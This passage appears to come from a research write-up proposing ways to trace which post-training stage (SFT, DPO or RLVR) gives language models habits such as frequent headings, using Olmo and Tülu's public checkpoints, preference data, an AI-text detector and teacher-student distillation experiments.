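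Some checks need no new training. Olmo and Tülu have public data and checkpoints, so anyone can count a feature in the SFT responses, in the preferred and rejected responses, and in the model's output after each stage. If headings are common in the SFT text and equally common on both sides of the preference pairs, SFT is the more likely source. *Chunky Post-Training* suggests this kind of comparison to explain why some habits grow during DPO and others shrink. Running Pangram on every checkpoint, instead of only the first and last, would show at which stage the detector's result changes.

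None of this shows how the teacher acquired its style, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their models' intermediate checkpoints. A researcher could instead use an open model such as Olmo, treating its SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints as three separate teachers and training a fresh copy of the same base model on each one's answers. If only the students of the DPO and RLVR checkpoints used many headings, the teacher would have acquired the habit during preference training, even though the students acquired it through SFT.
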